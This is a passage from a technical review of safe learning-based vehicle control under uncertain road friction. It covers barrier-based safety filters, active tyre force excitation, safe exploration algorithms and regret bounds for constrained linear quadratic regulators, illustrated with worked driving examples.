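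The speed matters because the method holds the command constant while it collects data for a new model. During 2 seconds of data collection, a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres. A car that met unexpected snow at 20 metres per second would travel 40 metres in that time on a command chosen for another surface. The resulting model is also rough. Its stated error bound is 0.9, which is larger than the two learned coefficients in the equation for the wheel speed, whose magnitudes are 0.24 and 0.52. The bound holds with a confidence of only 70 per cent, which is hardly enough for a safety case.

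### Protecting a probability instead of a distance

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, apply the barrier idea to a probability. Their car has to keep to its lane on a road with unknown friction. Let $\Psi_k$ be the probability, given what the car believes about μ at step $k$, that it will stay within its lateral limit over a fixed number of future steps. If the required probability is 0.9, the filter accepts a command only if

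$\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{k+1}] - \Psi_k}{\Delta t} \ge -a\,(\Psi_k - 0.9)$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. This has the same form as the control barrier condition, with $\Psi - 0.9$ as the margin. Since $\Psi$ already looks ahead, the filter has to check only the next command. Wang and colleagues prove that if the car starts above 0.9 and always satisfies the condition, the expected probability never falls below 0.9.

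The belief about friction is a normal distribution, which the car updates after each measurement $M_k$:

$\mu_k = \mu_{k-1} + w\,(M_k - \mu_{k-1}), \qquad w = \dfrac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}$

Here $w$ is the weight of the new measurement, $s$ is the standard deviation of the previous belief and $n$ is that of the measurement noise. The less certain source gets less weight. Suppose the initial estimate of μ is 0.9, for a dry road, but the real value is 0.35 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the initial belief also has a standard deviation of 0.3, ten typical measurements bring the estimate down to 0.40. If the initial belief is overconfident, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate after ten measurements is still 0.78. The formula also shrinks the standard deviation of the belief with every measurement, even if the surface has changed.

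The team tested the filter in simulation with a detailed tyre model. In 30 runs on ice, with μ between 0.2 and 0.4, the filter kept the safety probability above 0.9 however short the planning horizon was. Two other controllers left the lane when they planned 10 steps ahead, but not when they planned 20. Further tests on icy, wet and dry roads varied the initial belief, the noise and the permitted lateral error. Wherever the problem had a solution, the filter met its target at speeds similar to the other controllers' speeds.

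Wang and colleagues also let a passenger give instructions, which a language model turns into a lateral limit and an initial belief about friction. When the passenger wrongly said that an icy road was dry, the initial estimate of μ averaged between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the language model. Measurements brought it down to about 0.35, and between 94 and 100 per cent of the runs stayed safe. When the passenger repeated the mistaken instruction, the system used the record of the first drive to interpret it, and all the runs were safe.

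These tests were easier than real driving in two ways. The simulated car received direct, if noisy, measurements of μ, which a real car driving gently cannot get. The permitted lateral error was 3, 5 or 10, presumably in metres, while an ordinary car has less than a metre on each side of its lane. The guarantee is also weak for a public road. It applies to an average, so very safe runs can offset dangerous ones, and $\Psi$ depends on the car's belief. If that belief strongly but wrongly favours a dry road, the car will calculate a high probability of staying in its lane and accept a command that takes it off the road.

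### Learning behind a filter

A filter can prevent unsafe actions without improving the learner's driving. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, argue that filtering alone does not ensure that the policy improves stably or needs fewer corrections. Suppose the policy proposes 90 km/h for the wet bend and the filter reduces this to 60. The car gets through and earns a good reward. If the program records 90 as the action, the policy learns that 90 was a good choice. Even with correct records, the policy can keep proposing unsafe speeds indefinitely, because the filter always prevents the consequences. New data can also make the policy forget useful behaviour.

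The SOAR-Flow method starts with a policy trained on recorded driving and continues to train it while the car drives. The policy is a neural network that turns random noise into a proposed driving reference, which a model predictive controller then tracks. Before execution, a filter predicts the resulting motion and checks a barrier condition at every predicted step. The plan must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the car safe. If the proposal fails, the filter searches for one that passes.

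Li and colleagues turn the filter's corrections into training data in several ways:

- The program credits each reward to the action that the car actually carried out.
- When the filter corrects a proposal, the policy trains towards the corrected version.
- A separate network predicts how often the filter will have to step in later, and the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to many corrections. It can learn, for instance, to slow down early so that the filter never has to brake.
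- Records of past returns keep the program from undervaluing behaviour that already worked, which helps the policy retain its earlier skills.

The extra training signals fade as the predicted number of corrections falls, so that the policy can find better ways to drive than the filter's suggestions. The filter stays in place throughout. In a driving simulator and on an uncrewed ground vehicle, Li and colleagues report better driving and less reliance on corrections. They tested the policy with and without the filter, since a filtered run alone cannot show whether the policy itself has improved.

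SOAR-Flow does not solve unknown friction, because its filter uses a fixed model of the vehicle. If that model assumes dry asphalt, the policy learns to propose commands that would be safe on dry asphalt. The number of corrections then falls even though the car is no safer on a wet road. Fewer corrections show that the policy's commands satisfy the filter more often, which indicates greater safety only if the filter's model is accurate.

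### When the filter's assumptions fail

All these designs depend on correct error bounds, on accurate sensors and on enough remaining grip to carry out the override.

If the error bounds are too narrow, the damage can still be limited as long as the errors are small. Li and colleagues prove that if $h$ falls short of the required value by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it eventually falls no lower than about $-\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the margin that each step must preserve. In the cruise-control example with steps of 0.1 seconds, $a = 0.5$ gives $\rho = 0.95$. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of the predicted 4, $h$ falls short by 0.36 metres per step and could fall to about −7 metres. The car would then be following 7 metres too closely but would not yet have crashed.

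This result requires the shortfall to stay bounded and the filter to keep finding commands that pass. It applies well to wind, which adds a force of limited size, but poorly to lack of grip. As the margin shrinks, the filter commands harder braking, but the tyres still deliver only 2 m/s², so the shortfall grows with every command.

Sensor errors change the filter's value of $h$. If the radar overestimates the gap by a constant 2 metres, the car follows 2 metres too closely, and a designer can allow for that in advance. Errors in speed are worse because they tend to appear during a skid. If the wheels turn 20 per cent too slowly while the car is travelling at 24 metres per second, a speed estimate based on them is 19.2 metres per second. The filter then overestimates $h$ by nearly 9 metres and may release the brakes too early. Switching to a fallback controller that uses the same sensors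 doesn't help, because it has the same error. If the sensors miss the car in front altogether, the filter can't protect the gap to it.

Even a filter with perfect information cannot save a car that is already in an inevitable collision state, where there is too little grip for any command to avoid a crash. Separate filters can also fail to account for the friction circle, which limits the tyres' combined braking and cornering force. Suppose one filter protects the gap to the car ahead and another protects the lane, and each approves a command that uses 80 per cent of the grip. Together the commands need 113 per cent, so the tyres slide. The two filters have to share one limit on the combined force, and the car needs a trustworthy lower bound on μ before the emergency begins to set that limit.

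## Gathering information without leaving the safe states

Gentle driving gives only a lower bound on μ, however long it lasts. This is not enough for automatic emergency braking, which needs a high-confidence estimate of μ before it starts, as *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) points out. The car hits the obstacle if the system overestimates μ, and the driver loses trust in the system if it underestimates μ.

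To learn more, the car has to load its tyres on purpose. It could brake hard on an empty stretch of road, but using 60 per cent of the grip on dry asphalt would slow it at 5.3 m/s², or 19 km/h every second. The passengers would dislike this, and a car close behind might not react in time.

### Driving one axle while braking the other

*Online and Offline Identification of Tyre Model Parameters* (Albinsson, 2018), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a test called active tyre force excitation. The engine applies extra force to the front wheels while the brakes apply an almost equal opposing force to the rear wheels. The car's speed barely changes, but every tyre works much closer to its limit. The car records force and slip during the test, fits a tyre model to them and uses the model to find the peak force. A driver or an on-board system can request a test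 when needed, and cars can share the results.

On one test vehicle, the engine could raise the force at the driven wheels by about 4,000 newtons per second. In a 1,500-kilogram car with half its weight on each axle, the front tyres reach 60 per cent of their grip on dry asphalt at roughly 4,000 newtons, so the test takes about a second. At 20 metres per second, the engine is then delivering an extra 80 kilowatts, which the rear brakes turn into heat. On ice with μ at 0.1, the front tyres reach their full grip in less than 0.2 seconds. The program has to detect the approaching peak and end the test within that time, or the wheels will spin.

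The test also reduces the safety margin. Tyres that drive or brake hard have less grip left for steering, as the friction circle describes. If the rear tyres run out of sideways grip first, the car can spin, so a straight road is the best place for a test. If a child runs out during the test, the car must first stop driving the front wheels. At 20 metres per second, each tenth of a second this takes adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

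### How much force the test needs

Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues (2016), in *Design of Tyre Force Excitation for Tyre-Road Friction Estimation*, worked out how much tyre force a test needs to estimate friction. They used recordings from a mobile rig that had braked three tyres on wet asphalt and on gravel until the wheels locked, so the peak friction was known for all six combinations of tyre and surface. They then gave an estimator only the part of each recording below a chosen force and compared its estimate of the friction coefficient μ with the measured peak. They repeated this 30 times with artificial noise similar to that in their earlier vehicle experiments.

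The table gives the share of the available grip that the tyres had to use before the average error in μ fell below 0.1. The Dugoff model is a brush model variant that assumes constant pressure under the tyre. The Magic Formula is a flexible curve with more parameters.

| Tyre model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Brush model | 77.5% | 75% |
| Dugoff model | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Magic Formula, four parameters | 51% | 65% |
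| Magic Formula, three parameters | 29% | 60% |

With perfect sensors, the best model would need to use 29 per cent of the available grip, which on dry asphalt means a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², close to everyday braking. Sensor noise doubles the grip needed and removes most of the advantage of the more flexible models. Improving the wheel-speed and force signals might therefore help safe testing more than improving the tyre model.

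An error of 0.1 is still large. It was 12–14 per cent of μ on the wet asphalt and 13–22 per cent on the gravel. If μ is 0.5 but the car estimates 0.6, it expects to stop from 80 km/h in 42 metres but needs 50. The error in a single test can be larger, since 0.1 is an average over six combinations of tyre and surface. A planner should therefore assume a μ lower than the estimate, even after a successful test.

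The required force also varies widely between tyres and surfaces. Using the brush model, Prokeš, Albinsson and Laine (2016) found in *Quantification of Excitation Required for Accurate Friction Estimation* that it ranged from 54 per cent of the grip in the best case to 94 per cent in the worst. A test at 94 per cent brings the car close to losing control.

Albinsson and colleagues favour a plain ramp, in which the force rises steadily until the test ends. The car can run a ramp without knowing the friction coefficient μ in advance, whereas to stop at 60 per cent of the limit it would have to know the limit first. The data from a ramp also remain usable if the car aborts the test.

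The same group had already tried the method in a moving car rather than on a rig. In *Identification of tyre characteristics using active force excitation* (2015), they report simulations and vehicle experiments in which they could estimate the current μ without measuring the car's speed over the road. The assumption they used instead made the estimate sensitive to noise in the wheel-speed signals.

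A test measures only the road under the tyres, and friction may be quite different 30 metres further on. A car at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, so it can't test often enough to track these changes. An occasional test is more useful for checking the camera's estimate of the road surface, for example by revealing that a road that looks wet is icy.

### Exploring only while a way back exists

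Active excitation varies the tyre forces while the car's speed and path stay nearly the same. But some unknowns, such as an icy patch further along the road or stronger wind at a greater height, show up only in places the car has not yet been. *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability* (Cao and Coogan, 2023) describes a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for exploring such places.

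The designer supplies a region to avoid, a goal, and an initial conservative region where a known controller can keep the vehicle out of danger forever. The goal lies outside this conservative region, so the vehicle has to leave it to reach the goal.

A Gaussian process estimates how the ice or wind varies from place to place, with bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean. From these bounds, the program calculates a box at each future step that should contain every state the vehicle could reach under a given plan. It needs to follow only two opposite corners of the box, which is much cheaper than simulating every possibility. The boxes shrink as data arrive. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

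1. It looks for a plan whose boxes all avoid the danger and whose last box lies inside the goal. If it finds one, the vehicle carries out the whole plan and the algorithm ends.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan that explores and then returns to the conservative region, again with every box clear of danger. It prefers uncertain places, especially those near the goal. The vehicle saves this plan and carries out only the first command.
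3. If neither search succeeds, the vehicle continues with the last saved plan, which ends in the conservative region, where the known controller takes over.
4. The vehicle measures the effect of the ice or wind where it is, updates the bounds and starts again.

In the safety proof, the vehicle begins in the conservative region, and every command it carries out belongs to a plan that leads to the goal or back to safety. It therefore always has a safe command, even when a search fails. The bounds hold for the whole unknown function at once with a stated probability, so the risk does not build up from one step to the next. The conservative region stays fixed, but as the boxes shrink, the vehicle can travel further from it and still have a guaranteed way back.

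Cao and Coogan tested the method in two simulations. A car had to pass obstacles on a road with icy patches, and a multirotor drone had to climb about 10 metres through unknown wind. At first, neither could find a plan certain to reach the goal. Each explored for a few steps until it found such a plan, then carried it out.

The wind simulation captures the real problem better than the icy road does. Wind adds a force that depends on height, and the drone can measure it even in gentle flight. For the car, Cao and Coogan model ice as

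$\dot v = \big(1 - g(X,Y)\big)\,u$

where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the loss caused by ice at position $(X,Y)$. Ice in this model weakens every command by the same proportion, so the gentlest touch of the brakes reveals it completely. Real ice hardly affects gentle braking, and the car would come back from its exploration with only a lower bound on the grip. The ice in the model doesn't affect steering either. The acceleration limit is 600, presumably in metres per second squared, which is nearly 70 times what tyres deliver on dry asphalt.

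The method was also far too slow for real-time control. Each command for the car lasts 0.05 seconds but took about 18 minutes to calculate. A command for the drone took about nine minutes. Sampling the Gaussian process took about 60 per cent of the car's computing time and could run in parallel, but even without that step the car's program would be more than 8,000 times too slow.

### Stopping when more data would not help

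A car that explores everything it safely can will waste time learning things it never uses. Prajapat and colleagues address this with SageDynX, an algorithm that compares two plans for the same task. The pessimistic plan must stay within the limits and return to a known safe set under every model that still fits the data. The optimistic plan has to be safe under only one of these models, which the algorithm assumes is true. The car never carries out the optimistic plan, which is used only to estimate how much there might be to gain.

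Learning stops when

$J_{\text{pess}} \ge J_{\text{opt}} - K\varepsilon$

Here $J_{\text{pess}}$ is a reward that the pessimistic plan is sure to earn, $J_{\text{opt}}$ is the most that the optimistic plan could earn, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance and $K$ is a constant.

If μ could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9 on a bend 100 metres long with a radius of 100 metres, the speed is 62 km/h under the pessimistic plan and 107 km/h under the optimistic one, a difference of 2.5 seconds. If data narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the difference falls to less than half a second, which a designer might accept. If the speed limit is 60 km/h, the two plans are the same from the start, so the car does not need to test its grip for this bend.

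Until the rule is met, the car looks for a plan that is safe under every remaining model and that, under at least one of them, leads to a state where the models still disagree. The car can't be sure of reaching that state, because its dynamics are not fully known, but it gains information either way. It either collects the intended data there or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong along the way. The car then plans again from where it is, always keeping a way back to the safe set but seldom having to use it.

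Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the system stays within its limits at all times and stops exploring after a finite number of rounds. Its final plan then performs almost as well as the best plan that could be made with full knowledge of the dynamics, excluding plans that go too near the limits. But the method can miss a good way of driving if every route to it passes through behaviour that the car can't verify as safe.

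The number of measurements needed rises steeply with the required precision. For a common type of Gaussian process and a system with $n$ state variables, the upper bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{2n}$. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound for any algorithm, which grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{n/2}$. With four state variables, and ignoring constants, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the upper bound by about 33 and the lower bound by about 7.

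Noise limits the achievable precision, because small errors can grow over the length of a plan. The simulated car plans 31 steps ahead. If errors can grow by 10 per cent per step and an equal error occurs at every step, the total may reach 182 times the size of that error by the end of the plan.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulations of a car following an oval track and a drone tracing a heart shape in a constant wind. They measured regret as the distance from a controller that knew the true dynamics. They compared SageDynX with a controller that never learned and with one that explored first, for 1,000 steps with the car and 500 with the drone, before starting the task. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had roughly a tenth of the regret of either, with no observed violations. Part of its lead over the two-stage controller comes from that long exploration phase, and a shorter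 one might have narrowed the gap. Planning for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, within its 60-millisecond step.

This method's speed makes it more practical than Cao and Coogan's, but its car simulation is no closer to a wet road. The model has no grip limit. The car mainly has to learn its air resistance, which is about 1,600 times as strong for its mass as that of the car in the headwind example. Even at full power it can't hold more than about 25 km/h, and when it stops accelerating it slows about twice as fast as real brakes can manage, so it can get back to a safe state unusually easily.

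The strict guarantee also does not cover these runs because, to save time, the program checked each plan against 15 sampled models and left out the extra margin that the theory requires for such a small sample. If one in 50 plausible models would lead to a crash, there is a 74 per cent chance that 15 samples would include none of the models that crash.

### A return path in traffic

Both methods assume that the designer can name a safe place to return to. This is easy for the drone of Prajapat and colleagues, which can slow down and hover almost anywhere. A car's nearest equivalent is to stop, which works well on an empty, level road because a stationary car stays put whatever the value of μ. But a stopped car may slide on a steep icy hill, and in the fast lane of a motorway another car may hit it from behind.

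To be sure of stopping within the distance it can see, the car has to drive at a speed that is safe for the lowest friction it might meet. If the friction coefficient μ might be as low as 0.1 and the car can see 150 metres ahead, the limit is 62 km/h, even if everyone else is driving at 90 km/h.

Prajapat and colleagues make even stricter formal assumptions: the safe set never shrinks, the car can stay in it under every plausible model, and the car can move between any two states in the set within a fixed time. The last assumption can hold on a racetrack, where a car can return to an earlier position by driving another lap, but not on a motorway, where it can't go back 100 metres. A designer could avoid this problem by describing the set in terms of speed and gap instead of position.

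Other drivers make the first assumption much harder to satisfy. Suppose the learning car is travelling at 25 metres per second with a long gap ahead. Another car cuts in 20 metres in front of it at 22 metres per second and immediately brakes at 5 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the learning car can avoid a collision only if μ is at least 0.57. It stops in time on a dry road, but on a wet road with μ at 0.5 it no longer has a return path, even though it drove correctly and its model may have been perfect.

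*Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) allows the safety limits to change at every step, for instance to keep the car clear of other vehicles. Its safety filter keeps the next state within the limits with a stated probability, using a margin that shrinks as the car learns more about the disturbances. The method assumes an exact model of how the car responds to commands, so it suits unknown wind better than unknown friction.

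The guarantee covers only the next step and holds only if some command satisfies the limits. If none does, Farokhi and colleagues suggest raising the permitted risk until one qualifies. That is a sensible way to choose a command after another car has cut in, but it doesn't restore the return path. The risk per step also has to be tiny, because at ten commands a second, a 1 per cent risk per step permits an average of one violation every ten seconds.

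Active excitation needs less from the surroundings than exploring new states does, because the car stays in its lane at nearly constant speed. If the car can abort the test within 0.2 seconds, it needs about 4 metres of extra room ahead at 20 metres per second. It also needs a straight road and enough spare grip to steer. The car could also test friction at low speed by braking hard on an empty side street before joining faster traffic. At 18 km/h, it needs only 13 metres to stop, even on ice with μ at 0.1. But the main road may be icier than the side street, and a slow test can't show whether water on the road will lift the tyres at higher speed.

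## What has been proved about learning safely, and what it costs

A car that must stay safe while it learns gives up some performance, for example by braking to collect data or by driving slowly until it has estimated the grip. Schiffer and Janson prove how fast this loss must grow with the length of the drive in a system whose state is a single number. They measure the loss as regret, the learner's total cost minus the expected cost of a reference controller that was given the dynamics from the start.

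### The model as a speed controller

In the equation from the first section, $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$, let $x_t$ be a car's speed error, its speed minus its target speed in metres per second. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and $u_t$ is the change of speed that the controller commands for that step, so a command of −0.2 is a deceleration of 2 m/s². If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the error stays the same until the controller acts, and every command has the intended effect. Air resistance makes $a$ slightly smaller, and a heavy load makes $b$ smaller.

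Each step adds a penalty of $q x_t^2 + r u_t^2$, where $q$ is the weight on speed errors and $r$ is the weight on strong commands. Minimising this penalty over the long run is called the linear quadratic regulator problem. Without safety limits, the best controller is linear, $u_t = -K x_t$ with a fixed number $K$. If $a = b = 1$ and the two weights are equal, $K$ is 0.62, so each command is meant to remove 62 per cent of the speed error within a tenth of a second. If $r$ is 100 times $q$, $K$ falls to about 0.1, which passengers would find more comfortable.

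The safety condition keeps the expected next state between a lower and an upper limit:

$D_L \le a\,x_t + b\,u_t \le D_U$

The random push $w_t$ does not appear in the condition because its average is zero. A strong push can therefore take the actual speed error past the limit without violating the condition. No controller could prevent this if the pushes were normally distributed, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

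To keep the actual speed within limits, a designer has to set tighter limits on the expected speed. Schiffer and Janson give a formula for the margin between the two in their companion paper. Suppose the speed error must stay within 1 m/s for an hour with 99 per cent probability, and the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the margin has to be 5.1 standard deviations, or 0.26 m/s, and the expected error must stay within 0.74 m/s.

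### An hour's drive with the algorithm

The algorithm must be given the number of steps $T$ in advance, because $T$ determines how long it explores. If $T$ is 36,000 and we ignore all unstated constants, it runs as follows.

1. It receives the ranges for $a$ and $b$ and the starting controller, which must keep the expected state at least $b/\log T$ inside the limits, here about 0.1 m/s.
2. It explores for about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, or 19 seconds. At each step it tosses a coin and adds or subtracts $1/\log T$ from the starting controller's command. Taken literally, this speeds up or slows down the car by an extra 0.95 m/s² at random, ten times a second.
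3. It estimates $a$ and $b$ by regularised least squares. The error is of order $T^{-1/4}$, here about 0.07.
4. It checks whether the random pushes are large enough for the safety limits to matter, and picks a controller accordingly.
5. For the rest of the hour, it clips each command to the range that is safe for every $a$ and $b$ still possible.

In step 4, the algorithm checks whether the best unlimited controller would ever break the limits. That controller leaves a fraction $a - bK$ of the error after each step, so its expected next state exceeds $D_U$ only if $x$ is above $D_U/(a-bK)$. The expected state never exceeds $D_U$, so the actual state can exceed it by at most the size of the largest push. With $D_U = 1$ and commands weighted 100 times as heavily as errors, the limit starts to matter when a push can exceed about 0.1 m/s.

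The headwind in the earlier example slowed the car by 0.3 m/s², or 0.03 m/s per step. Gusts of that size count as small noise. When the noise is small, the algorithm keeps the controller from its warm-up estimate for the rest of the drive, so the car stops learning after 19 seconds. If the noise can be large, the algorithm re-estimates $a$ and $b$ at the start of each round and uses a controller that takes the limits into account.

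### Clipping one command

Suppose the upper limit on the speed error is 1 and the present error is 0.9. The controller may accelerate only if $0.9a + bu \le 1$ for every possible pair of $a$ and $b$. If $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst $a$ is 1.1. The error would then grow to 0.99 with no command, which leaves 0.01 for the command's effect. The worst $b$ is 1.5, because it makes the car accelerate most, so the largest safe command is 0.01/1.5, or about 0.007.

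If a push has already taken the error to 1.2, the car has to slow down. The worst $b$ is now the smallest one, because it makes the brakes weakest. The error could grow to 1.32, so the car has to remove 0.32 to bring it back to 1. The brakes may work at half strength, so the command must be −0.64 or lower.

| Possible values of $a$ and $b$ | Upper limit on the command at $x = 0.9$ | Upper limit on the command at $x = 1.2$ |
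|---|---|---|
| $a$ from 0.9 to 1.1, $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.007 | −0.64 |
| $a$ from 0.98 to 1.02, $b$ from 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.078 | −0.24 |
| Exactly $a = b = 1$ | 0.100 | −0.20 |

With time steps of 0.1 s, the car with the wide ranges has to brake at 6.4 m/s² where 2 m/s² would be enough, so poor knowledge makes the ride less comfortable even when nothing goes wrong.

If the ranges are too wide, the car may have no safe command. Suppose there is also a lower limit of −1. With the wide ranges and a speed error above 1.67, any command strong enough to satisfy the upper limit with weak brakes would break the lower limit with strong ones. With the narrow ranges, this happens only when the speed error is above 14.3. The assumption that the starting controller is safe rules this out at the beginning, so the initial ranges must be narrow enough for the pushes the car will meet.

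### What the theorem guarantees

Schiffer and Janson prove two things about this algorithm, whatever the true $a$ and $b$ in the initial ranges:

- **Safety.** The expected state stays within the limits for the whole run with probability $1 - o(1/T)$. The chance of even one violation shrinks faster than $1/T$ as the run gets longer.
- **Cost.** With the same kind of probability, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from constants and powers of $\log T$.

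The safety guarantee cannot reach 100 per cent if the pushes are unbounded. An algorithm that had to be certain could never use what it has learned, because any set of measurements might have come from a very unlikely series of pushes.

Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ means that the average extra cost per step falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes a drive four times as long. With regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the rate in earlier work, halving it takes a drive eight times as long. For the hour's drive, $\sqrt{T}$ is 190 and $T^{2/3}$ is 1,090, but the unknown constants could easily outweigh this difference. No algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in general, because when the safety limits are very loose the problem becomes the ordinary one without limits, and earlier work had already proved that $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate for that problem.

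Regret also depends on the reference controller. Earlier papers compared their learners with the best safe linear controller, which must react equally strongly to errors in both directions. This suits a car poorly, since driving 1 m/s too fast into a bend may be dangerous while driving 5 m/s too slowly is only annoying. Suppose the limits are 1 above and 5 below the target, $a = b = 1$, and pushes can be as large as 2. A linear controller must then remove at least two thirds of every error to respect the upper limit, although two sevenths would be enough for the lower limit alone.

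Schiffer and Janson use truncated linear controllers instead. Such a controller follows $u = -Kx$ as long as that keeps the expected next state within the limits. Otherwise it gives the command that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit. It can correct gently most of the time and brake hard only when necessary, so low regret against this reference is a stronger result. The best safe controller of any kind might be better still, and the companion paper leaves open whether a learner can match it at either rate.

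### How obeying the limits can help the car learn

The companion paper shows that safety limits can speed up learning, even though they forbid the most informative experiments. Schiffer and Janson call this effect "free exploration".

A linear controller produces poor data for learning $a$ and $b$. If the command is always $u = -Kx$, the next state is $(a - bK)x$ plus a push, so we can estimate $a - bK$ from the data but not $a$ and $b$ separately. For example, if $K = 0.5$, a car with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, because both halve the error at each step.

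Now suppose the error reaches 3 and the upper limit is 1. The linear command would be −1.5, which would bring both cars to an error of 1.5 on average. The safety check changes the command to −2, so the expected error is 1.0 for the first car and 1.1 for the second. Because the clipped command departs from the fixed relation between state and command, the data can now be used to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately, without a random test.

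This affects the regret because of a trade-off. After $n$ steps of exploration, the error in $a$ and $b$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the limits matter, the proof can only guarantee that the extra cost per step is at most proportional to this error. The total is then of order

$n + \dfrac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$

which is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is of the same order. If the controller clips its commands in a constant fraction of all steps, however, the estimates keep improving without further tests. A round of $n$ steps then costs about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sqrt{n}$, and all rounds together cost about $\sqrt{T}$.

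When the pushes are small, the algorithm reaches $\sqrt{T}$ in another way. When no limit is active, a small error in the parameters raises the cost only in proportion to its square, so the warm-up error of $T^{-1/4}$ adds about $T^{-1/2}$ per step, or $\sqrt{T}$ in total. Clipping happens in at most about $T^{-1/4}$ of the steps and adds about $T^{-1/4}$ to the cost each time, which also totals $\sqrt{T}$. The 2025 paper's main advance is to show that every noise distribution it allows falls into one of these two cases. The companion paper had proved $\sqrt{T}$ only for noise that can carry the state from one limit past the other in a single step, and $T^{2/3}$ for the rest.

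Free exploration helps the proof more than it helps a car. To ensure it happens, the algorithm chooses the plausible values of $a$ and $b$ whose controller removes errors most slowly, so the state reaches the limit more often. Engineers usually want a car that rarely needs its safety filter.

The benefit may also take impractically long to appear. Normally distributed pushes always count as large because they have no upper bound, even if their standard deviation is only 0.05 m/s. Suppose the controller removes 10 per cent of the error at each step and the limit is 1 m/s. Clipping then starts at a speed error of 1.11 m/s, nearly ten times the error's standard deviation, and occurs in fewer than one in $10^{21}$ steps. The theorem still holds because this fraction is constant, but no car will drive long enough to benefit.

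### Earlier and later results

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, showed how to learn the dynamics of a system with several state variables while keeping it within limits. They first design a controller that respects the limits for every model within the initial error bounds, even when random test commands are added. After the experiment, they estimate the dynamics and design a better controller in the same way.

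The theorem in their paper shows that the relative extra cost of this final controller shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the experiment, plus a term for the safety margin. That term disappears once the errors are small, unless the ideal controller operates right at the limits. Schiffer and Janson credit the paper with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The theorem doesn't state this rate, but one gets it by exploring for $T^{2/3}$ steps and then using the final controller, as in the trade-off above.

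Their simulation suggests that the safety margin has an abrupt effect. The system had a position and a speed, and the command changed only the speed. With model errors of 0.05 or more, the problem behind the performance guarantee had no solution, whereas at 0.03 or less the result was almost optimal. Tighter position and speed limits also left less room for test commands. A car has the same difficulty in a narrow lane, where it has little room to experiment but most needs good data.

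*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that improves the controller during the run, without restarts, and proves regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The main difficulty is that switching between two safe policies can be unsafe. For example, a car can safely drive fast with a long gap or slowly with a short one, but if it switches from the first to the second too quickly, it may close the gap before it has slowed down. The algorithm therefore moves gradually from the old policy to an intermediate one that is safe under both the old and the new estimates, and from there to the new policy.

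Their upper bound on regret grows quickly with the size of the system. The track car in the first section had five state variables and two commands. If each has an upper and a lower limit, the bound is about 280 times as large as for one state variable and one command, ignoring constants. The actual regret may grow much more slowly.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) was the first to prove that $\sqrt{T}$ regret is possible in several dimensions. The proof assumes normally distributed pushes and a weaker kind of safety limit. The algorithm first picks the policy that would perform best if the remaining uncertainty turned out favourably. It then mixes this policy with a known safe one, using as much of the first policy as it can while still proving that the mixture is safe.

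| Result | State variables | Safety limits | Random pushes | Reference controller | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Several | State and command, always | Bounded | Best safe linear | $T^{2/3}$, if used after exploration |
| Li and colleagues | Several | State and command, with high probability over the run | Bounded | Best safe linear | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Schiffer and Janson, companion paper | One | Expected state, with high probability over the run | Extremes about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer | Best in a general class | $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if pushes are large |
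| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 paper | One | Expected state, with high probability over the run | As in the companion paper | Best truncated linear | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Several | State and command, with a set probability at each step | Normal | Best linear under the same limits | $\sqrt{T}$ |

The probability in the last row applies to each step separately. To expect no more than one violation in an hour of 36,000 steps, a designer would have to limit the risk to 1 in 36,000 per step. The regret bound and the minimum run length both depend on the inverse of this risk, so a stricter limit can loosen the bound and lengthen the run needed before it applies. Hutchinson and colleagues also compare their learner only with linear controllers, and they consider it unclear whether Schiffer and Janson's one-dimensional method extends to several dimensions.

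### How long the drive would have to be

All these regret bounds describe what happens as $T$ becomes large. One condition in the 2025 paper shows how large that can be. To bound the effect of small deviations on later costs, Schiffer and Janson use a lemma whose proof requires the errors in $a$ and $b$ to be below

$\dfrac{1}{\log^{46} T}$

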